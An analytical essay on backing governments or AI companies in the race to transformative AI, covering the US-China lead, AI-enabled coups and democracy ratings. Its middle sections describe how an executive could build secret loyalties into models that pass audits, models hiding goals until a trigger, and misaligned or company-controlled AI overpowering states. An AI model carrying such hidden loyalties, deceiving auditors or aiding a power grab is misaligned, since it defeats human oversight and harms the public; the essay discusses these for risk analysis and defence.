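# Which governments and AI companies should lead in transformative AI, and should anyone back them?

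## What does it mean to back a leader in AI, and who is in the running?

Backing a leader in AI means helping one country or company build the most powerful systems before its rivals do. People who recommend this are usually thinking of transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating scientific research. They reason that whoever builds it first will make decisions that everyone else has to live with, so it is worth trying to influence who that will be.

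In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asked which governments are least likely to use advanced technology to entrench the dominance of one group. Entrenchment here means that a person or group makes its power so secure that others can no longer remove or check it. He also asked which governments are most likely to keep the future open, by avoiding irreversible choices and leaving time for the rest of the world to progress. He did not feel "great about" any government, and he raised similar questions about the companies and the people who run them. Karnofsky was then co-head of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He has since gone to work for Anthropic, one of the companies in the running, whose president is his wife.

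### Why being first might matter

Karnofsky imagines a system that automates scientific and technological work, so that inventions arrive far faster than human researchers could produce them. If this happens mainly in one country, its government would decide whether and how to regulate the new technologies, and the people who run the leading companies there would have influence with that government. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

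Many important technologies never gave their inventors this kind of power, as Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and today every developed country has electricity. He says the same of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where the country in second place has a slightly worse version and catches up later. His exception is a system that improves itself so quickly that a rival six months behind would face technology from another era. He doubts this will happen, and adds that if it did, nobody would have time to check whether the system still did what its builders wanted.

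The industrial revolution fits his list badly. Britain industrialised well before its rivals and dominated world trade and the seas for much of the nineteenth century. But its lead lasted decades, while leads in AI last months. A short lead gives lasting influence only if something decisive can happen during it, and the case for backing anyone depends heavily on that condition. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* compares AI with the industrial revolution in the size of the change, which leaves open whether the first mover keeps any advantage.

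### Two frames and four transitions

Karnofsky calls the view that what matters most is who develops transformative AI first the "competition" frame. Against it he sets the "caution" frame, on which what matters most is that nobody develops it in haste or in conflict. The caution frame rests on a ranking of the ways in which the world might pass into a future that advanced AI dominates. From worst to best:

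1. Misaligned AI. The systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend, and they push humans aside or kill them.
2. Adversarial technological maturity. Humans keep control of their AI, but rival countries or coalitions hold technology that lets them copy AI workers, or even digital people, without limit. Each has reason to expand as fast as it can before the others do. One person or regime might end up entrenched for good, and fear of that might start a war early.
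3. Negotiation and governance. Countries plan ahead and agree on limits, for example on how many digital people each may create and where.
4. Reflection. The world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out together what they want. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the "Long Reflection".

Karnofsky does not treat the order as absolute, because an adversarial world in which people who deliberately inflict suffering gained power could be worse than misaligned AI.

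Who leads matters more for some items on this list than for others. If the AI is misaligned, it makes little difference whose it was. The leader's character matters much more if the technology works as intended, because a leader with a long head start could use it to entrench itself or to get the others to negotiate. Karnofsky allows that a government could adopt the competition frame, get far ahead, and then make good enough decisions that the adversarial stage never arrives.

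The two frames often lead to opposite recommendations. Someone in the competition frame wants the right country or company to build faster, and may favour a hard line towards its rivals. Someone in the caution frame sees haste as one of the main dangers, wants warmer relations between the great powers, and would rather discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI. They would therefore see a grant that speeds up a well-run AI company as harmful, while someone in the competition frame would see it as useful. But a cautious person might still want one country to hurry now, so that it gains a large enough lead to slow down later.

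Karnofsky took both frames seriously, though he feared that people would overrate competition. How much weight each deserves depends a good deal on how hard it is to keep AI aligned, and researchers disagree widely about that.

### What backing looks like

Backing covers any deliberate help to one contender, including obstacles put before its rivals. The motive need not be lofty. An investor who wants only a return still moves the recipient forward. The main forms, with an example of each:

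- Investing. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019.
- Taking a job. Yao Shunyu returned from the United States and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Zilan Qian of the research centre GovAI, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns against reading much into such cases: of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.
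- Export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. Since 19 November 2026 a US Commerce Department rule has extended licensing to computing power that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to the Reuters report that appeared as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.
- Subsidies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States.
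- Lobbying. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to protect AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted works, and argued that China would otherwise win.
- Public endorsement. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", a remark that 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes as the plain logic of the race.

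These acts differ in whom they help. An export control helps every American company, and so in part does a chip subsidy, whereas taking a job at a company or investing in it helps that company, often against an American rival. Wanting the United States to lead does not settle whether to back OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Who is in the running

The contenders are companies. When people say that the United States is ahead of China, they mean that companies based in the United States have better models than companies based in China. Neither government trains the leading models, but each can regulate, subsidise or buy from the companies on its territory, and might one day take them over. That possibility is a large part of why a company's nationality matters.

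The main American companies are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led public models on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives both scores and places OpenAI, Google and Meta between them.

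China's AI developers include the large internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, more recently the phone maker Xiaomi, and the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Most of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This has made the models popular abroad, including in the United States, but it earns little money. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic take in. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

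Companies elsewhere are further back. In May 2025, the French firm Mistral released a model that scored 135 on the main index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 at the time.

The lead among American companies changes hands quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the same index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. Backing a particular company therefore means relying on a lead that has recently been less stable than the American lead over China.

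### How large is the US lead?

The lead in months is usually the time between when the American frontier reached a given score and when a Chinese model matched it. The frontier is the most capable set of models at a given time.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In its data through December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For example, models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba released between September and December 2025 scored about 145, slightly below the 147 that OpenAI's o3 had scored in April. Each score has a margin of error of several points in either direction, so the average gap is more reliable than any single one.

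The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on benchmarks from five domains and estimated that the model was about eight months behind. CAISI has a stake in the result because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. But Epoch is independent of the department, and its similar finding makes the estimate more credible.

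Some estimates are shorter. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This compares open and closed models rather than countries, but Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. To the extent that theirs were the best in that period, China was at most four months behind on average. The lag was longer on hacking and other cyber skills, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

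In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and only the newest American models scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute then wrote that China "has caught up", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Results from harder tests count against his claim. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. The Decoder reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 exploit-writing tasks, the American models gained full control in 20 and K3 in none. CAISI cautions that its overall cyber score for K3 rests on that one set of tasks. The results also cover only cybersecurity, and there is no obvious way to convert counts of steps and exploits into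 a lead in months.

Percentages are the least helpful measure of the gap between American and Chinese models. The Next Web (2026) relays a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" by March. The number comes from Arena, a site where people vote between two answers, and where Anthropic's model had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's 1,464. The zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so a percentage gap between ratings means very little. The 39-point difference implies that voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap in October on another benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Those 2.3 points could represent two weeks of progress or a year, depending on how fast scores on that test are rising.

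All these figures are based on public release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months, its author's personal guess, to the usual six or seven.

The same article distinguishes the current American lead from the lead American companies would have if Chinese companies could not learn from them. It draws on estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that alone should put them 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that China makes up about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model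 on the answers of a more capable one. That leaves a lead of about six and a half months, close to the gap that Epoch observes. Evidence on distillation is scarce, so this match supports the estimate less than it appears to. But if the estimate is roughly right, American companies lose about half of their potential lead through their own products.

Those companies have begun to close the leak, and the November rule on rented computing power added a further constraint. The Business Times cites unnamed insiders who say that Z.ai has missed its date for GLM-5.5, and that if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects to take a year or more between major models instead of six months. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, a projection that starts from an estimate of three to six months for open-weight models. At the end of 2026, six to nine months was a fair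 estimate of the general lead, though with more uncertainty than that range suggests.

Nobody has settled how many months of lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before the United States slowed down, and none of them had a clear answer.

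## What would make a government or company less likely to entrench its own power?

Rulers have always needed other people to arrest opponents, collect taxes and keep power stations running, and any of these people might refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals had caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned within ten months.

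*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, cites this episode as an example of a check that advanced AI could remove. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs people who might refuse orders. The report goes through the ways this could happen. It is a good starting point for judging governments and companies, because a safeguard is useful only if it blocks a route that someone could actually take.

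The risk that soldiers will refuse orders is an old check on rulers. It was never very reliable, and plenty of soldiers have fired on crowds. But a ruler who expects some refusals has to keep enough people content or afraid, and cannot be sure in advance how many will obey.

### What kind of AI would it take?

Today's AI systems could not replace an army or a civil service. Davidson and colleagues write about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They acknowledge wide disagreement about when such AI will arrive, if it does.

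Their estimate of its scale starts from Epoch AI's projection that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI systems use computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between one million and ten billion of them at once. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American worker does about 1,800, so together they would match 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. Even the low end would give one company a workforce a quarter that size, and the authors think the high end is more plausible. The calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption about efficiency, which nobody can yet check.

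### AI workforces that obey one person

Davidson and colleagues first describe the danger of an AI workforce with what they call a singular loyalty, meaning that it puts the orders of one person, or a few, ahead of everything else. In their military example, officials buy robots to replace human soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. When he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

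Nobody in this story had to be planning a coup when the robots were bought. The officials were in a hurry, and the head of state wanted what heads of state usually want. According to the paper, the most plausible cases begin this way, with someone who wants much less than total power.

Simply banning AI systems from obeying leaders would not work, because leaders have legitimate authority and an army that ignored its government would be dangerous too. It is hard to say in advance what an AI system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. An AI system is also easier to deceive than an official who follows the news, because whoever runs the system can feed it a false account of events.

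A loyal AI workforce would also help a ruler stay in power. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could even replace the people who had helped him, so generals and ministers who foresee this have a good reason not to help.

### Secret loyalties

Anyone can object to a robot army that openly answers to one man. A secret loyalty is harder to oppose, because the system appears to serve its owner and the law while it works for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the likeliest person to create one is an executive at a leading AI company, though an official, an employee or a foreign government might also do it. In their account it happens in stages:

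1. The company automates its own research, so that AI systems do most of the work of building new models.
2. The chief executive orders these systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Few humans are left who might notice.
3. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors.
4. Governments and armed forces buy the successors, which pass the usual security tests.
5. When the moment comes, the systems act for the executive.

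Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a certain signal appears, but these demonstrations do not show that a model could flexibly pursue one person's interests in unforeseen situations or pass that aim on to its successors. Reportedly, the deception is still basic and easy to find, and inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult at present.

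Detection methods will improve too. Auditors can test a model on vast numbers of inputs, study the activity inside it and search its training data for anything suspicious. But they will struggle if the company has much better AI than they do, or if it withholds the training data for security reasons. A company that is willing to show auditors this material therefore gives a better sign than one that only offers assurances that its models are clean.

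### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A few people could also keep the best AI for themselves. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce that number further. Within a company, the chief executive might let only a few people use the newest model, perhaps for sound security reasons.

With that kind of access, a small group could design weapons without employing engineers who might alert the authorities. It could also hack the state's autonomous weapons. It wouldn't have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. Or it could act more quietly, using AI to produce propaganda and find loopholes in the constitution.

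Exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse. An executive with far better AI than the auditors have could hide an AI system's secret loyalty from them, and a president with the best strategic advice could work out how to get loyal systems into the army. Exclusive access also depends least of the three on what governments buy, because a group with its own weapons would not need loyal machines in the state's forces.

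### Countermeasures, and how far to trust them

Davidson and colleagues ask AI companies to publish rules that forbid their models from helping with a coup, and to let several independent groups test whether the models comply. Companies should also search their models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and secure their models well enough that even senior executives can't use a version without safeguards. They should tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and give several independent parties access to the most capable systems. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* also recommends monitoring how people inside a company use its models.

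The report recommends that governments write these duties into contracts and laws, and staff both the executive and the legislature with people who understand the technology. Armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. The report also advises against merging AI development into one national project unless other risks make that necessary.

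They believe such measures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work begins now. No one has tested that claim, and a leader on the way to seizing power could repeal many of the rules. They respond that removing some of the rules would take more than one person, and that a leader who never sees an opening may never try to seize power.

Written rules give less protection than they appear to. *The Law of Constitutional Capture*, an article on comparative constitutional law, argues that legislatures and courts cannot by themselves restrain a dominant leader. Laws hold because people expect one another to uphold them, and such a leader is unusually able to change those expectations. For example, a court order stops a president only if officials think other officials will obey it.

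Safeguards can also be a pretext for entrenching power. In a comment on a LessWrong post of the report *AI-enabled coups*, a reader imagines leaders who install their own allies to supervise AI companies and call this protection against a coup. The reader offered this as food for thought, without endorsing it. A simple test of any proposed overseer is whether the measure would still look like a safeguard if the other party appointed the person.

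### Entrenchment without a coup

A group that never seizes power can also become impossible to remove. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and fairly content. If most of its income came from taxing AI profits, that reason would weaken, even if nobody wished the workers any harm. Companies that profit from replacing people could then spend some of the money on shaping laws and opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, similarly told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that power could concentrate gradually as well as through a deliberate grab.

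Elected leaders can take this slower route on purpose, for example by using better surveillance and policing against their opponents. Ekiert and Dasanaike (2024) describe a point at which the process becomes very hard to reverse. They distinguish democratic erosion, which voters may still be able to halt at an election, from "dictatorial drift", in which executive power has become so concentrated that no regular procedure can undo it. For anyone choosing whom to back, whether a government has reached that point matters more than how well it governs now.

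AI may also strengthen the people who hold rulers to account. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) find that AI helps citizens to organise and makes corruption harder to hide, though they accept that it also gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) expects that voters could have AI agents check a politician's statements against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements.

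These advantages are real and may well matter most over the next few years. But finding out that a minister is corrupt only helps if someone can then do something about it, by voting, striking or going to court. If a government no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes, those citizens could be well informed and still have little influence over it. The two arguments are still good reasons to ensure that opposition parties, journalists and ordinary citizens have capable AI of their own.

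### How likely is extreme concentration?

Few people have tried to estimate how likely these routes are. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, arrives this century, and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

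More than half of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company come to about 8%, roughly a third of the total risk. The author rates these lower because a government can notice that a company on its territory is growing too powerful and step in.

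The figures are a mix of gut estimates and the output of a simple model. The model's inputs are themselves more detailed gut estimates, so it can make the author's opinions consistent but can't test them. The author describes the ranges around the estimates as wide. The post appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so it provides little independent support for Forethought's own report on coups.

The assumption about alignment greatly affects the forecast. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. If alignment has an even chance of being solved and superintelligence is certain to arrive this century,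 the 23% would contribute between 11 and 12 percentage points to an overall forecast. This calculation is crude, because a small group might also hold power for a while with systems it wrongly believed to be loyal.

The threshold of 25 people also excludes a ruling party of a thousand members that nobody could remove, and a country that permanently dominated the others. Both would be entrenchment in the ordinary sense, so entrenchment must be more likely than the narrower outcome.

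The order of the routes deserves more confidence than the total, because anyone can examine the argument for that order. States have police and armies and AI companies do not, so it makes sense to worry more about heads of government than about chief executives. Backing a company can reduce the risk from one of the two largest routes while increasing the risk from the other. Helping a company in a democracy may make an autocracy less likely to take the lead, but it also makes that company a more useful partner for a president who wants to stay in office.

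### Could a company overpower a state?

The low figure for company leaders depends on governments noticing what is happening in time. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how they might not. She first observes that people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Developers already use it to find and fix software flaws that other AI systems can exploit, and police may one day need it against intelligent drones. This works tolerably well for now because the leading companies are only a few months apart, so one company's models can help guard against another's.

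That could change once AI does most AI research. Suppose research speeds up tenfold and one company is three months ahead. By the time its rival reaches the point where the acceleration began, the leader will have made progress that would previously have taken 30 months, and its systems will be far more capable. Cotra worries that neither human institutions nor any other AI would then be a match for them. If the leader were Anthropic, for example, people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection against Claude.

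The company could then sell the government AI that it has built to be loyal to the chief executive. Or it could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that would seriously threaten the US military.

Cotra stresses that all this depends on how much research speeds up. If research only doubled in speed, a three-month lead would be worth six months of progress at the old rate. American companies were about that far ahead of China at the end of 2026, and that lead has not let anyone overpower their rivals.

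Other obstacles lie outside the software. Weapons require factories, materials and testing, which take time and are hard to hide. Data centres stand on some government's territory and draw power from its grid, so that government could try to shut down the AI systems they run. Christiano, who is concerned with runaway AI rather than ambitious executives, warns that this is harder than it sounds. No company earns as much as 1% of what the world produces, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, so any company would start far behind in resources. And until a company has automated its own work, its leader, like a dictator, needs the cooperation of people who might refuse.

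Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, thinks it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies. The executive branch would then have great influence over what the models are trained to value and when they are released. Nationalisation would stop a company from taking over, but it would give the president the same systems. This concern fits the estimates above, in which heads of government account for most of the risk.

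Cotra favours two rules, both checked by a third party. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. The first rule would deal directly with exclusive access, since American companies often use their best models for months before releasing them. But it would also put systems that are good at hacking or weapons design on the open market, and give rivals newer models to distil. The effectiveness of the second rule depends on how well the available methods can find secret loyalties.

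### A checklist

These routes suggest eight criteria for a government or company that wants the world's trust. Each criterion needs a sign that outsiders can look for, because every candidate will claim to meet it.

| Criterion | Sign in a government | Sign in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must agree to any major use | Using armed force at home takes orders from more than one office, and the orders pass through humans who can refuse | No executive can lift a model's safeguards or change whom it obeys without the consent of others |
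| Others can remove the leader | An incumbent has lost a vote and left office | People whom the leader does not control can dismiss him |
| Outsiders can inspect | Courts, legislators and journalists can examine how the government uses AI and publish unwelcome findings | Independent evaluators see internal models and training data, and may publish what they find |
| Rules forbid serving one faction | Courts have enforced the law against the leader, and officials obeyed the courts | Models refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company's executives, and outside tests confirm this |
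| Others have access to the strongest systems | The legislature, the courts and the opposition have AI as good as the executive's | Little time passes between the first internal use of a model and access for outsiders |
| Leaders understand the risks | Official plans cover misaligned AI, and misuse by the government itself | Safety plans cover misaligned AI, and misuse by the company's own executives |
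| Leaders keep promises that have become costly | The government has given up emergency powers on time | The company has kept a safety promise that delayed a product or lost it a contract |
| Leaders leave large decisions open | New powers expire unless legislators renew them, and other countries have a say before any irreversible step | The company names decisions that it will not take alone, and someone else can veto them |

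Consent, removal, inspection, rules and shared access all limit what a leader can do. They should usually count for more than understanding, promises and openness, which are evidence about what a leader is likely to want. Good intentions are hard to verify, leaders change, and someone who wants only a little more power this year may want much more once they can get it.

Some of these signs can mislead. Training AI to obey the law is a strong safeguard where courts are independent, but where the ruler writes the law, it is close to training AI to obey the ruler. An inspection is weak evidence if the company chooses what the inspectors see. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, would be harder to mislead. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #197* in December 2026 that OpenAI has announced it will allow them in at least some form, and how much this helps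 will depend on the form. A record of keeping promises is also weak evidence if keeping them never required a sacrifice.

The last criterion concerns what happens after a coup more than how to prevent one. Even a kind and competent group might be wrong about what is worth doing with the future, and if it could not be removed, nobody could correct the mistake. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* makes the related point that when fewer people hold power, fewer systems of values are likely to shape what happens. It acknowledges that diversity has costs as well as benefits. But a leader who leaves decisions open keeps the benefits available and, unlike one who settles everything early, does not have to be right the first time.

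### Where the criteria conflict

A company cannot be fully open and fully secure. A foreign spy or dishonest employee who steals a model gets all its abilities and may be able to remove its safeguards. Protecting the model means giving fewer people access to it, which would also suit a chief executive planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues call for both strong security and transparency, which are compatible up to a point. A company can publish the rules its model follows without helping thieves much, and it can let a few vetted inspectors see the rest without taking copies. A backer should worry more about very tight security combined with no outside inspection than about either alone.

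Sharing access to a powerful AI system also has risks, because the more people can use it, the more of them might use it to make a weapon. Some people argue that concentrated power would be safer, since somebody has to stop dangerous technology from spreading. That is a reason to restrict particular abilities, such as designing a pathogen, but it doesn't show that one group should control everything else AI can do. Cotra also warns that if regulators kept several companies level with one another, the tighter race would leave each of them less time to make its systems safe.

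Requiring many people to agree can also block a decision to stop. A company that needed six signatures to release a model should not need six to withdraw it. So requiring many people to consent is a good sign only for acts that increase someone's power or are hard to reverse.

Firm rules also conflict with keeping decisions open. A ban on AI-enabled coups that could never be repealed would permanently settle part of the future, but one that is easy to repeal gives little protection against a popular president. Constitutions usually deal with this by making amendment slow and requiring broad agreement, which would also suit rules about whom AI obeys.

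Government oversight of AI companies creates the most difficult conflict. It is the main reason the estimate for company leaders is as low as 8%, but an official who can inspect a model, delay its release and rewrite its rules is also well placed to make it serve the president. Oversight by officials who answer to courts and legislators as well as the executive reduces the danger from companies without adding as much to the danger from heads of government.

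## How do the United States and China measure up?

Two annual ratings of the world's governments, published in March 2026, placed the United States far above China. Both also lowered the American score, one of them by more than in any year since 1789. The gap favors backing the United States, but the decline weakens that case, because the ratings describe 2025 and the decision concerns whoever holds power when transformative AI arrives.

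### Level and direction

The Liberal Democracy Index from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project with its main institute at the University of Gothenburg, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive and equal civil liberties. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the United States a score of 0.57 for 2025, ranking it 51st of 179 countries, and China a score of 0.04, ranking it 171st. A year earlier, the United States scored 0.75 and ranked 20th.

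Drops of that size are rare. Only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly scores, which go back to 1789, show a larger drop in a single year. The largest was 0.49, in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany occupied it.

V-Dem now classifies the United States as an electoral democracy, after more than 50 years as a liberal democracy, the highest of its four classes. Voters in an electoral democracy can still replace the government in a fair election, but the government faces fewer restraints between elections. China is in the lowest class, closed autocracy.

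The American score fell mostly because the media became less free and Congress failed to hold the president to account. V-Dem's measure of legislative checks on the president dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. Between 2023 and 2025, the score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73 and the score for civil rights from 0.94 to 0.82. The score for checks by the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues write that Congress let the president take over much of its power to spend and investigate. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters.

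The other rating, Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), is milder. It gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down from 84, and still counts it as free. China has 9, the same as the year before. Its score for political rights is −2 out of 40, because Freedom House deducts points when a government deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a territory.

The American decline also began well before Trump's second term. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that the country's score has dropped 12 points in two decades, under presidents of both parties. The average for European Union members fell by 4 points over the same period, according to Democracy Without Borders.

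### How far to trust the ratings

Both organisations rely on expert judgement, as Pew Research Center points out, and experts can be biased in the same direction. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared such scores with objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections. The objective measures showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy, which suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem partly addresses this problem by having several experts, typically five or more, rate each indicator independently, although this offers less protection if they all get their news from the same sources. It also publishes a range, which for the United States in 2025 runs from 0.51 to 0.62.

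Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators also criticized the 2026 report in a commentary added to it, calling some of its conclusions overstated and its language inflated. They consider the boundaries between the four classes arbitrary, since countries on either side of one may be very similar. They did not dispute the American fall, which they called "the big story". So the change in the country's label deserves less weight than the change in its score.

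A harder problem is that the raters must decide what counts as a failure of oversight. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 2025, and a majority that agrees with its president has little wish to obstruct him. Nord and colleagues think Congress is giving up its constitutional role, but a Republican might say that voters are getting what they chose. Nord and colleagues' case is strongest where the president withheld money that Congress had already voted to spend, because that overrides a decision Congress made.

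China's steady score also needs careful interpretation, because at 0.04 it has almost no room to fall. The index would barely change if the government tightened control further. Freedom House left its score for China unchanged in a year when officials cracked down on small but increasingly frequent protests.

### Can anyone remove the leader?

Americans have often voted out their leaders, including in recent elections. Trump lost the 2020 election and left office in January 2021, and voters then voted out the Democrats in 2024. Freedom House gives full marks to the 2024 elections and to the opposition's chance of winning power. The constitution also bars anyone from being elected president more than twice.

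However, Trump's supporters disrupted the transfer of power in 2021 by attacking Congress to stop it from counting the votes. Prosecutors charged more than 1,500 people over the attack, but on the first day of his second term Trump pardoned nearly all of those convicted, which weakens the deterrent against another attempt.

He has also tried to change how elections work. An executive order of March 2025 would have required voters to prove their citizenship, but a federal court permanently blocked it in October, and the government appealed. At his request, Republicans in Texas, Missouri and North Carolina redrew congressional districts to gain about seven seats in the House of Representatives. California's Democrats responded with a map intended to win them five. Redistricting can't affect the Senate, and it matters in presidential elections only in Maine and Nebraska, which award some electoral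 votes by district.

V-Dem's experts assess the conduct of elections only in election years, so none of this has yet affected that part of its score. The score of 0.57 is therefore calculated as if elections were still as good as in 2024. Staffan Lindberg, who founded the V-Dem Institute, said that the midterms of November 2026 would be "a critical test" (V-Dem Institute, 2026). Ratings that reflect them are due in 2027. Midterms cannot remove a president, but they can give his opponents the power to investigate him.

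Chinese voters have no such opportunity, because no other party may compete for power. In 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, abolished the president's two-term limit by 2,958 votes to two. It gave Xi Jinping a third term in 2023 by 2,952 votes to none. His more important post, as general secretary of the Communist Party, has never had a formal term limit. Party elders forced out two general secretaries in the 1980s, so removal is possible, but it would now take a revolt by people Xi has largely chosen himself.

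### Who has to agree, and who can refuse?

The Insurrection Act of 1807 lets an American president send troops into a city without anyone else's approval. In 2025 Trump used other laws to send the National Guard to several cities whose leaders did not want it. Judges objected, and in December the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the Guard in Chicago while the case continued. He then announced he was withdrawing it from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

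The tariff case of February 2026 is more ambiguous. The Supreme Court ruled that an emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs, and two of Trump's appointees joined the majority. Trump called the justices "fools" and imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues see this as a way around the court. But by turning to another law, the administration accepted that it needed one, which is different from ignoring the ruling.

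The record is worse in less important cases. Nord and colleagues also report that the administration has refused to follow some court orders. Freedom House counts hundreds of lawsuits, many of them successful in the lower courts, but finds that the Supreme Court often let the disputed measures continue until a final ruling. By then a dismantled agency may be hard to rebuild. The president has also removed people who could refuse an order or report it. He dismissed the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies and removed senior people at the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the FBI whom he did not consider loyal.

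China's army belongs to the Communist Party. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, but this did not stop the operation. Other officers carried it out, and a military court sentenced Xu to five years in prison. Command of the army has since become concentrated in fewer people. The party named seven men to its Central Military Commission in 2022, including Xi Jinping as chairman. By the end of January 2026, purges and investigations had left only Xi and one other member.

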